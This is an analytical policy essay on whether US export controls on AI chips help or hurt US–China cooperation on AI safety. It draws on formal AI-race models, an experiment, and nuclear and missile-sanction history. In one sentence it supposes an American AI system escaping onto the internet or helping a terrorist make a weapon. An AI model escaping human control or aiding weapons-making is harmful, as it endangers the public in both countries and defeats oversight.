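Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, in comments to ABC News, what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute. A country without frontier models has few accidents to report and little to teach others about testing. It also has no share of the profits that safety rules would protect, so it might see little reason to help write them.

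*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain that would give the laggard a stake. In its model, two states do research over many periods. New discoveries bring benefits but sometimes cause harm that spreads to both states, and the first state to reach transformative AI wins a large prize. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons contains a similar bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

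The leader could offer the laggard money instead of technology to stop racing, but the laggard would refuse and keep racing. It would expect the payments to stop once the leader was so far ahead that the laggard could no longer race effectively. Sharing technology solves this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats.

This bargain is almost the reverse of McGuire's. He expects a wide gap to make China accept limits and fear of the United States to make it keep them. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard's ability to catch up makes the leader keep its side of the bargain. When the prize for winning is high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. If the gap is too large, the laggard cannot compel the leader to make a deal. The model therefore counts against trying to make the lead as wide as possible, though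 it doesn't support removing every control.

If having a stake matters, Chinese interest in limits should grow as Chinese labs acquire dangerous models of their own. Mallaby expects something like this. He told The Wire China that if Chinese labs had a model with the unusual hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos within six months, Beijing would probably restrict it for fear of what it could do to China's own networks. He wants talks because of this shared interest.

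A country can have a stake in AI safety without having frontier AI, which is a problem for the argument. If an American system escapes onto the internet or helps a terrorist make a weapon, China suffers too. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggests that Mythos was a major reason for the return to talks in 2026, much as the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on reporting nuclear accidents. If so, a dangerous American model made China more interested in talking, even though China had no comparable model.

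China is also not really shut out, since its best models are months behind and its companies give many of them away. The argument might apply if China were two years behind, but McGuire expects a China that far behind to welcome limits.

### Racing and cutting corners

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the controls have intensified a race neither side can safely leave. He criticises the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage over all others. If both governments believe this, each may steer computing power to one or two favoured companies, and neither will consider slowing down. Triolo fears that Beijing might even move against Taiwan, whose factories make the most advanced American chips, if it thought American firms were close to AGI. Part of the essay draws on joint work with Alvin Graylin,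 a technology entrepreneur now at Stanford.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University similarly argues, according to the newsletter *China US launch AI dialogue*, that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become. She proposes starting with reciprocal exchanges on incidents and testing methods.

If the argument is right, Chinese labs will test their models less carefully after the controls tighten, but the available evidence cannot confirm this. Thorbecke reports that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any release in the past year, but that figure doesn't show whether the developers were more careful before. Two formal models make the logic clearer, though their results differ on whether a wide gap is dangerous.

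#### A model in which a wide gap is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

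Suppose a leader has capability 0.9, a laggard has 0.7, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.4. The laggard could beat that score with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of almost 0.3. It would get only 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, by letting the leader win, so it would overtake. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety level to 0.25, where the laggard gets 0.05 either way and gains nothing by overtaking. The leader then wins the race, with a 75% chance of causing a disaster.

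The leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here it is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Doubling the gap or halving the enmity would raise it to 0.5. A wider gap always makes this race safer, which is a point in favour of denial. But controls that doubled both the gap and the enmity would leave the danger unchanged.

Knowing the gap in capabilities adds to the danger. If capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give two such teams a 59% chance of disaster when they know each other's capabilities and 38% when neither knows even its own. The United States and China can both learn about the gap from public test results.

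#### A model in which a wide gap can be more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the leader always wins, so only the leader's carelessness matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the laggard can also take risks to try to win. Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge about a technology, and in every period each has some chance of moving up a level. A state can wait or deploy what it has. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning, but a less powerful version that it understands better is safer. There is no risk at the top level of knowledge. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster.

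The technology gap is dangerous when enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning, because the laggard then deploys it before understanding it. Catching up would make that laggard safer, because it could get the same performance at less risk. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits, and the gap is safer than a tie.

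In a simplified version of the choice, the laggard is sure to lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −*e*. If it deploys now, it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and some chance of winning. If neither happens, the leader wins.

| Laggard's chance of winning if it deploys | Enmity | Deploying is worth | Waiting is worth | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.50 | Deploys |
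| 5% | 0.5 | −0.525 | −0.50 | Waits |
| 5% | 0.8 | −0.78 | −0.80 | Deploys |

Controls that cut the laggard's chance from 40% to 5% make it wait, unless they also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, in which case it gambles. In the full model, too, greater enmity never lowers the risk. In one of Stafford and colleagues' own cases, with enmity at 0.3, the laggard deploys when each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster and can hold back when the risk is higher. With enmity at 0.6, states show restraint only when the risk is higher still.

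China in 2026 looks most like the first row because it is a few months behind and its models are good enough to matter. A lead of 18 to 24 months would reduce the danger only if a model that far behind could no longer give China a decisive advantage, and nobody knows whether that is true.

The players cannot sign a treaty in either model, so the connection with cooperation is indirect. A government that sees a gamble as its best hope has more to give up by accepting a limit. Both models also assume that losing is no worse than a disaster. A government that thought losing was worse would take greater risks than either model allows.

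#### Whether people behave this way

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied similar behaviour in people. They paired participants, who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

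The two hypotheses the researchers registered in advance failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants and found that players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had. Players also seemed to choose it more often when behind, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113).

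The paper's title therefore goes further than the data support. The better-supported finding is that people copy a rival's recklessness. If governments behave the same way, Chinese caution will depend more on how careful American labs are than on how far ahead they are. But the players were individuals with small stakes and no way to negotiate.

#### Whether China is racing at all

Graylin himself later raised the main objection to the idea that denial makes China race. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) argues that China is not in an all-out race to AGI. Beijing has done two things that a government seeking the strongest possible models as soon as possible would not do. It discouraged its labs from buying the H200, although the chip was better than any Chinese alternative, and it makes companies pass a security assessment before they release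 a model to the public.

The H200 decision is good evidence against a sprint, but it is also consistent with a longer race in which China first frees itself from American suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves suspect that denial sped up China's effort to build a cheap, self-sufficient AI industry. Many of the people Mallaby met on an eight-day trip to China in 2026 raised AI safety unprompted, but his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party was barely willing to do anything except accelerate.

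If Graylin and Rosenwasser are right, denial does less harm than Triolo fears, because the models are wrong to treat China as a desperate laggard. China would also give up less by accepting a limit on the most advanced systems, since it isn't racing to build them first. Its refusal to slow down would then need another explanation, such as suspicion or a wish to keep its options open.

### Rival institutions

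A country that can lose access to a technology has reason to build a replacement. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) describes the dilemma that states need foreign technology to reach the frontier, but relying on it exposes them to coercion. The same reasoning can apply to the bodies that write the rules for AI. If Washington might use an international AI agency to restrict China, Beijing will prefer an agency of its own.

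China has launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao notes that some people in Washington see it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI and chip supply chains. Chinese state media blame the United States for the split in global governance. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes Chinese experts who say that shared risks will remain even if one country wins the AI race.

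Denial can also directly exclude Chinese experts from shared institutions. Triolo points out in The Cairo Review that American blacklists make it harder for leading Chinese AI organisations to take part in international conferences. He wants Chinese companies admitted to the Frontier Model Forum, where American labs discuss safety, and he suggests relaxing controls on chips used to run finished models as a confidence-building measure.

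Some Chinese researchers want China to restrict technology as the United States does. A team has drafted a list of restrictions against the United States and its allies that covers 63 sectors, according to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026). The list is only a draft, but it suggests that one country's export controls can lead another to copy them. Two countries that deny each other technology would have even less to share in a common safety body.

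Countries that come to depend on China's technology may follow its institutions. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe how BIS ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreigners access to its two strongest models, the first American export control on an AI model itself. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone. The day after the order, the Chinese lab Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and advertised it as free of borders. The government later reversed the order. OpenRouter is a service that connects users to many models. Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

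Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the timing of Z.ai's release as a response to the order. But no lab can build a model overnight, so the order could at most have changed when Z.ai released the model and how the company advertised it. Chinese models are also cheap, which would attract users whatever Washington did.

The effect of denial on China's choice of institutions is just as hard to isolate. Even without the controls, a rising power has reason to want its own organisation, and the Trump administration's rejection of global AI rules leaves room for one. Showing that the controls mattered would require evidence that China moved particular proposals out of shared bodies after particular restrictions. So far China has worked through both its own institutions and shared ones. It presented its own network of AI safety institutes at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, more than two years after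 the first chip controls, and Thorbecke reports that it backs two AI initiatives at the United Nations.

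## Nuclear weapons: China's refusal of limits while it was behind

China turned down the nuclear limits that other countries offered until it had built the weapons it wanted. It did make its own proposals to restrain the leading nuclear powers, some of them sweeping. If being behind makes China want limits on the leader, the effect should appear in nuclear weapons, where China has trailed the United States since the People's Republic was founded, and by a far wider margin than in AI.

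### From the Soviet refusal to the first bomb

The Soviet Union, China's ally, was the first country to deny China nuclear technology. It had agreed in 1954 to help China develop nuclear energy and later promised it a model atomic bomb. According to the historians Shen and Xia, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to help because he needed Mao's support in a power struggle at home. A crisis over Taiwan in 1958 unnerved Soviet leaders, and in June 1959 Khrushchev withdrew the promise of a bomb. By August 1960 he had recalled all the Soviet specialists working on China's weapons programme.

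Moscow gave Beijing a different reason in the CPSU Central Committee's *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1959). Soviet leaders wrote that they were close to a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, and that the West might wreck the talks if it learned that China was getting a sample bomb and design data. They offered to keep helping China build a nuclear industry, to reconsider the question later, and to defend China with Soviet weapons in the meantime. The first effect of the test ban talks on China was thus to give Moscow a reason to withhold technology. That history makes Beijing's present suspicion that AI safety is another name for containment less surprising.

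The three powers concluded a treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, responded six days later with a much larger proposal. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* proposed that all countries renounce nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks. The first steps would include ending all tests, even underground ones, and closing all foreign military bases.

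China's response to the actual treaty is better evidence than this proposal. The treaty put a modest restraint on the leading nuclear powers, much as McGuire imagines an AI agreement doing, and China rejected it. McGuire's supporters could cite the proposal, since a weak China was asking for limits on stronger powers and offering to accept them too. But the nuclear powers were almost certain to refuse, so China gave up nothing by making the offer, and it was building a bomb at the time.

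China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued that day, calls the 1963 treaty "a big fraud" meant to preserve the three powers' monopoly. The government also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It argued that the nuclear powers were "haughty" because others had no bomb, and that a complete ban would become more likely once their opponents had one. This argument is the reverse of McGuire's theory, but it also helped the government justify its test.

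Losing Soviet help did not stop China for long. It tested a hydrogen bomb in December 1966, and Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, notes that none of the other four early nuclear powers moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb as quickly. But Shen and Xia point out that Soviet aid had laid the foundation for China's program, so the case doesn't show what China could have done alone. Nobody can know whether China would have signed the test ban treaty in 1963 if the Soviets had given it the sample bomb.

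The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, 19 years before China did. If a gap that long didn't make China accept limits, a lead of 18 or 24 months in AI might not either. McGuire attributes China's distrust of arms control partly to its never having been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He could also reply that his theory requires China to lose hope of catching up. In 1963 China had good reason for hope, because it needed only one working bomb to break the monopoly and was about a year away from having one.

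### Why China joined the treaties in the 1990s

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. It gave up little by joining, because the treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states. China kept its arsenal, while almost every other member promised not to build one.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 required more, because a country that cannot test will struggle to develop new warheads. China had been preparing for it for ten years. *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray, 2015), a history of the Chinese neutron bomb, describes how weapons scientists warned China's leaders in 1986 that the superpowers might agree on a ban. The scientists proposed testing faster to finish their warhead designs before a ban, and the party's Central Committee approved and funded the plan.

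From 1990 to 1996 China ran a rapid series of tests to complete warheads for two new missiles, one of them for submarines. For much of this time it publicly supported a test ban. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996), which announced another test, dates this support to October 1993. China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996, began a moratorium the next day and signed the test ban treaty on 24 September. According to *China and weapons of mass destruction*, China had conducted 45 tests in all.

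China was still far behind the United States when it signed, so it does not always insist on equality before accepting a commitment that requires sacrifices. Historians and analysts have offered several explanations for the change, with different implications for technology denial.

One explanation for China's agreement to the test ban is that it already had enough weapons. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996), which announced the end of testing, described China's nuclear force as "capable and effective". The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) says China meant its last tests to produce smaller and more powerful warheads, which would let missiles fly further, before the ban made testing impossible. If this explanation is right, technology denial delays agreement, because China takes longer to build enough capability to accept limits.

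Others think China's scientists and diplomats learned from meeting foreign arms control experts and brought some of their ideas home. If so, denying China technology would matter much less than denying it contact with those experts. Chip controls would harm cooperation mainly when they came with blacklists or visa rules that kept Chinese experts away from meetings.

China may also have cared about its image. It presented its decision to stop nuclear testing partly as a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons, and continuing to test would have made it look isolated. A government with this motive might sign an agreement no matter what technology its rivals withheld. Denying it technology could still weaken the motive, since a country that can present itself as the victim of a blockade loses less face by refusing to sign.

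Gallagher (2019) argues in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* that China cooperated when its leaders believed the United States and other nuclear powers were moving towards its own approach, which emphasises declared intentions and rules of behaviour over numerical limits and detailed inspection. That belief repeatedly proved wrong. She rejects the ideas that China had caught up militarily or learned to think like Americans. If she is right, an American policy of keeping the largest possible lead gives China little reason to cooperate.

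The 1986 decision and the date of the last test best fit the explanation that China had enough weapons. But this explains when China signed better than why, because a country with enough weapons can also keep testing. China probably signed partly out of concern for its image.

The force China considered enough was also far below parity. The 1996 article *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* estimated that China already had the technical capacity to make its force two to three times larger. China was behind partly because its leaders had chosen to be, so the 1990s are an imperfect guide to its behavior now that it wants more chips than it can get.

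### The build-up and the claim that China is racing for parity

Zhang (2026) writes in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* that China has about 620 warheads, more than double the number in 2019, and that the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). China has refused to join their arms control agreements and has traditionally demanded that both make deep cuts first. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026.

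Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, argues that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity because it doesn't want to negotiate from "behind". He considers this a better parallel for AI than the arms control treaties that advocates of an AI deal cite. In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu (2025) finds that China has traditionally approached arms control as the weaker party, putting the development of its military capabilities ahead of reassuring others and keeping a great deal secret.

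If Kimmel is right, controls that keep China behind in AI also postpone serious negotiations. But it isn't clear that China wants parity. A thousand warheads would be less than a fifth of the American or Russian total, though closer to the 1,550 long-range warheads that New START allowed each country to deploy.

Fear could also explain the build-up. The American Spectator's *The Arms Controllers Are Back* summarises and attacks an argument by Fravel, Hiim and Trøan that China is expanding its arsenal because changes in American nuclear strategy frighten it, and that it might respond to American restraint. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, describes how each government misreads the other. American plans to limit the damage from a Chinese retaliatory strike strengthen Beijing's belief that Washington wants to be able to fight a nuclear war. American strategists see China's unexplained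 expansion as a sign that it might use nuclear threats to win a conventional war. Zhao sees little prospect of arms control agreements soon.

If China wants equality, it might negotiate over AI once it has caught up. If it fears losing the ability to retaliate, it might negotiate earlier, provided the United States limited whatever threatened that ability, such as missile defence. Neither explanation suggests that a wider American lead would lead China to negotiate.

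President Trump has described a Chinese offer that fits the bargaining argument better. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, he told Fox News that the Chinese say they will stop building nuclear weapons but ask whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). If his account is accurate, China has offered to cap its arsenal while behind, in return for US cuts. The United States would still have about five times as many warheads as China, so Beijing would not be demanding parity. But China has not confirmed the offer, and Trump called such cuts "a hard thing" for him to do.

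### Talks suspended in 2024 and a new dialogue in 2026

American and Chinese officials held arms control talks on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that China would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists four arms packages that the United States had announced since the talks, worth just over $1 billion in total and including drones and spare parts for F-16 fighters. The ministry said China would keep communicating about arms control only if the United States respected China's "core interests".

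In 2024, China halted nuclear arms talks with the US over weapons sales to Taiwan, which its foreign ministry said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). This is an example of linkage, in which a government makes cooperation on one issue depend on concessions on another. China could likewise stop talking about AI safety over restrictions on chips.

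But Taiwan matters more to Beijing than chips do, and Beijing's stated reason for suspending arms control talks may not have been its only one. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US* (Kulacki, 2024) suggests that disappointing results from earlier talks also played a part. China still cooperated on some nuclear issues, and later in 2024 it joined the United States in pledging to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control.

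In May 2026, Trump proposed that the United States, Russia and China cap their warheads, and he said that Xi had responded very positively. On 19 November, Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their agreement. Its two sentences on nuclear weapons repeat the old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They include no cap, timetable or inspections.

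The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that expectations had been low. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient". The three countries had made the same statement about nuclear war with Britain and France in 2022, and had used stronger words about disarmament then. The five have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

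Xi's own remarks may be more significant. The Arms Control Association noticed that he did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* that Xi also called for ways to communicate during a crisis. But one omission does not establish a new policy. Xi also warned Trump about Taiwan the same day, and he could still suspend talks over it again.

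China had agreed to talks and a shared declaration, the two lowest rungs on the ladder of cooperation. It did so on the day the American rule against renting advanced chips to China took effect. The new chip control did not stop Xi from agreeing to talk about nuclear risks, but he might have reacted differently to a proposal for inspections.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A country can be fairly safe with far fewer nuclear weapons than its rival. Suppose China had 200 warheads and an American surprise attack destroyed 95% of them. The ten that survived could destroy ten cities, enough to deter almost any attacker. Gallagher notes that Chinese leaders have long said they need only "the minimum means of retaliation". This helps explain how China could stop testing in 1996 while it was far behind.

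Second place may be less safe in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. If the best system can find and fix security flaws faster than the second-best can exploit them, the country in second place may deter nobody. The leader could also use its AI to speed up its research and pull further ahead. China might then never feel that it had enough, and might refuse limits for longer than it did with nuclear weapons. But a Chinese leader who thought second place was unsafe might also want limits on the United States more than Mao did, as McGuire would expect.

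AI agreements would also be harder to check than nuclear ones. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive material, so instruments in other countries can detect most tests, though very small ones are harder to detect. The United States has accused China of secretly carrying out a test equivalent to about five tons of conventional explosive (Weitz, *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*). China denies it, and outside experts find the evidence hard to assess. A CSIS analysis quoted by Iran Daily found no sign of a test on the alleged date in June 2020 but could not rule out a hidden one.

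A data centre training a forbidden AI model may look much like one serving customers. McGuire says that an AI agreement with China would currently be impossible to verify. If China were far behind, it would also struggle to catch American cheating. Gallagher says it raised a similar concern while negotiating the nuclear test ban. It accepted the need for on-site inspections, but worried that a few countries had advanced intelligence systems of their own while it would have to depend on the international one. China would need outside inspectors for an AI agreement too, but its tradition of secrecy would make it reluctant to let them into its own data centres.

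Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems might have better prospects than other AI or nuclear agreements. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of progress, and one was nuclear risk.

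Nobody offered China nuclear weapons technology in return for accepting limits. In 1959 the Soviet Union promised only to reconsider supplying it, and warned that a Chinese test could destroy the ban the Soviets were negotiating. The nuclear record is therefore evidence about whether being behind is enough to make China accept limits. It is weak evidence on proposals to trade chips for safety commitments, because China was never told what it could do to get the technology back.

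## Missile sanctions and the space ban: denial with and without terms for lifting it

In the 1990s the United States withheld satellites and fast computers from China because Chinese companies were selling missiles and missile parts abroad, and it told China which promises would end the restrictions. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from most direct work with China without naming anything China could do to end the ban. Comparing the two cases helps show whether the effect of denial depends on stating terms for lifting it.

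### Satellites as leverage

The promises Washington wanted concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement, not a treaty, that a few Western countries announced in 1987. China had no part in writing it. MTCR members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km or more, and of the parts and tools for making them.

Evan Medeiros, a China scholar who later advised President Obama, interviewed officials on both sides for his history of the negotiations, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002). He traces the American leverage to a concession Washington made in 1988. That year China sold Saudi Arabia about 30 medium-range missiles, reportedly for close to $3 billion. In September the US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, obtained a vague assurance that China would sell no more of them in the Middle East. In return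 he told China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that Washington would let American satellites fly on Chinese rockets. Each launch earned $15 million to $30 million, and for years Chinese launch companies depended mainly on American business, so Washington could hurt them by refusing export licences for the satellites.

Four bargains followed in the next decade or so. Medeiros covers all of them, and Scoblic (2000) gives the terms of the last in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*.

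| Years | American pressure | Chinese promise | What China got | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Sanctions on two companies for helping Pakistan's missile programme; no fast computers or new satellite licences | To observe the MTCR's guidelines | An end to the sanctions | China cancelled a missile sale to Syria but shipped missiles to Pakistan in November 1992 |
| 1993–94 | A ban on some high-technology exports to ten Chinese entities | To export no ground-to-ground missiles of the MTCR class | An end to the sanctions | Sales of complete missiles of this class stopped; sales of parts and production equipment continued |
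| 1998 | Diplomacy before a summit, without new sanctions | To prevent exports that could help Indian or Pakistani nuclear-capable missiles | A public statement by President Clinton that the US did not support Taiwan's independence | Chinese firms increased their help to Pakistan within months |
| 2000 | A halt to satellite licensing from February, and a threat of sanctions | To help no country build nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish export rules | A waiver of sanctions for past transfers, and a return to licensing | A Chinese company shipped missile parts to Pakistan, and new sanctions followed in September 2001 |

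The first bargain shows how vague the promises were. In June 1991 an American envoy offered to hold off the sanctions if China committed to the MTCR. China refused, and the sanctions took effect. In November Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing, the first senior American official to visit openly since the Tiananmen killings of 1989. The Chinese negotiators would say only that China "intends to" observe the guidelines, not that it "will observe" them. Baker told Congress that the pledge specifically covered the M-11, the missile that Pakistan wanted, but years later he acknowledged that the two sides had not agreed that it did.

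They also disagreed about what counted as a breach. According to a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation centre, China delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992. The State Department thought the evidence established only a transfer of parts, which carried lighter penalties. *Missile Sanctions on China and Pakistan* (1993), a Voice of America editorial giving the US government's view, said China had violated its pledge. China denied doing so. The US government did not publicly confirm that Pakistan had the missiles until 1999.

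Each new promise closed a gap in the previous one, and Chinese officials then found another. In 1995 they said they had accepted the MTCR's guidelines but not its annex, which lists the controlled parts and materials. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* notes that China had pledged to follow the original 1987 guidelines. Members had since extended them to any missile meant to carry a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. In 2001 China argued that its latest promise did not cover contracts it had already signed. Washington had tried to anticipate this kind of trouble by warning, in a November 2000 statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute, that the waiver would not apply to future transfers.

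The Congressional Research Service (2002), the research arm of Congress, reported that the sanctions of September 2001 again stopped satellite exports. China published its missile export rules on 25 August 2002, two months before a summit between President Bush and President Jiang Zemin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, the accompanying list of controlled items followed that of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members had not admitted it by 2015.

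The rules did not end the dispute. The Bush administration had sanctioned Chinese entities ten times by April 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), and the Obama administration did so 18 times between 2009 and the start of 2015. Still, Chinese companies went from offering complete missiles to half a dozen countries in the late 1980s to mostly selling parts and know-how to a few by 2001. Some of this change was a costly commitment. China cancelled a missile sale to Syria after Syria had made a down payment, even though a Chinese institute had designed the missile purely to earn money abroad.

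### Pressure, incentives and China's own interests

Medeiros concludes that American policy played a defining part in these changes, which "probably would not have occurred without US intervention". The Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*, a summary of his 2007 book on the same subject, repeats that American diplomacy had a significant and lasting influence.

He gives little weight to any Chinese wish to limit missiles for its own sake, because hardly anyone in Beijing wanted to do so. The state had cut its orders from the arms industry, which needed foreign sales to survive. Chinese strategists regarded missiles as ordinary weapons and thought it hypocritical of Washington to object to them while selling strike aircraft, which can deliver bombs farther and more accurately than missiles can.

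China's interest in good relations with the United States mattered much more. In 1991 Deng was trying to end the isolation that followed Tiananmen and to revive his economic reforms, and an agreement with Baker helped him against conservatives who wanted to confront the West. In 2000 China's leaders wanted a good start with whoever won the American presidential election. A Chinese official who took part in those talks told Medeiros that the pressure for a deal came more from inside China than from the United States.

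Others give the sanctions more credit for the deal of 2000. *China and Non-Proliferation*, an American participant's account in The National Interest, attributes it to threatened sanctions and the halt in satellite licences. Scoblic reports that one American official thought Beijing was partly repaying the Clinton administration for getting a trade bill through Congress, and that Beijing may also have wanted to head off a Senate bill that would have made sanctions compulsory. These explanations are compatible, because the threat of sanctions gave China a reason to settle and the election gave it a reason to do so that autumn.

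The 1993–94 round of sanctions is the best evidence on what sanctions can do by themselves. Within about a month of imposing them, Washington offered to waive them in exchange for a firmer promise, so the terms were clear and China could have met them. China refused even to talk. It returned to talks in January 1994, after Clinton had approved the sale of a supercomputer and exempted communications satellites from the sanctions. It proposed a settlement only after June, when he stopped making normal trade conditional on human rights. People who want to loosen the chip controls could cite this as a case in which relief restarted talks, but Washington still had sanctions it could offer to lift, and China promised more in 1994 than it had in 1991.

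Incentives of the wrong kind also failed. In 1998 the United States offered to support China's membership of the MTCR, allow more satellite launches and waive the satellite restrictions left over from Tiananmen. China refused because, Medeiros argues, it by then cared less about money for its rocket companies than about American arms sales to Taiwan. In September 1992 the first President Bush had agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, and the missiles reached Pakistan two months later, probably in retaliation. From then on, Chinese officials treated their missile promises as binding only while the United States showed restraint over Taiwan. They made the promises of 1998 when Clinton gave them the statement on Taiwan that they wanted.

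Clear terms worked better in nuclear trade. The United States and China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Washington would not put it into effect until it was satisfied that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons. In 1997 China published rules on nuclear exports and promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. Clinton approved the agreement the next year. American officials kept complaining about China's sales of reactors to Pakistan, but China kept its nuclear commitments far better than its missile ones.

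Medeiros attributes the difference to Chinese officials' beliefs. They had come to think that the spread of nuclear weapons was bad for China, so they had a reason to keep their promises after receiving the reward. They never came to think this about missiles. If he is right, an offer of chips could get China to sign an AI safety agreement, but China would reliably keep to it only if its leaders feared the AI systems it covered. It would then be better to trade chips for a promise to stop models from helping terrorists make weapons than for a promise to slow AI development.

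He also found that American policy could make China less cooperative. When Washington began planning missile defences, which Beijing feared would neutralise its small nuclear force, China went back on some of its missile promises and lost interest in new arms control agreements. By 2002 he doubted that more sanctions would help, because they did China little harm and its leaders had learned to disregard them.

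### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who oversaw NASA's budget in the House of Representatives, put the space ban into a spending law in April 2011. The ban forbids NASA to use its funds to plan or carry out any bilateral programme with China or a Chinese-owned company, or to host official Chinese visitors at its facilities. Multilateral work remains legal. Congress has kept renewing the ban, but later versions allow exceptions. NASA must certify to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that an activity will not give China technology or data that matter to American security or the economy, and will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has linked to human rights abuses.

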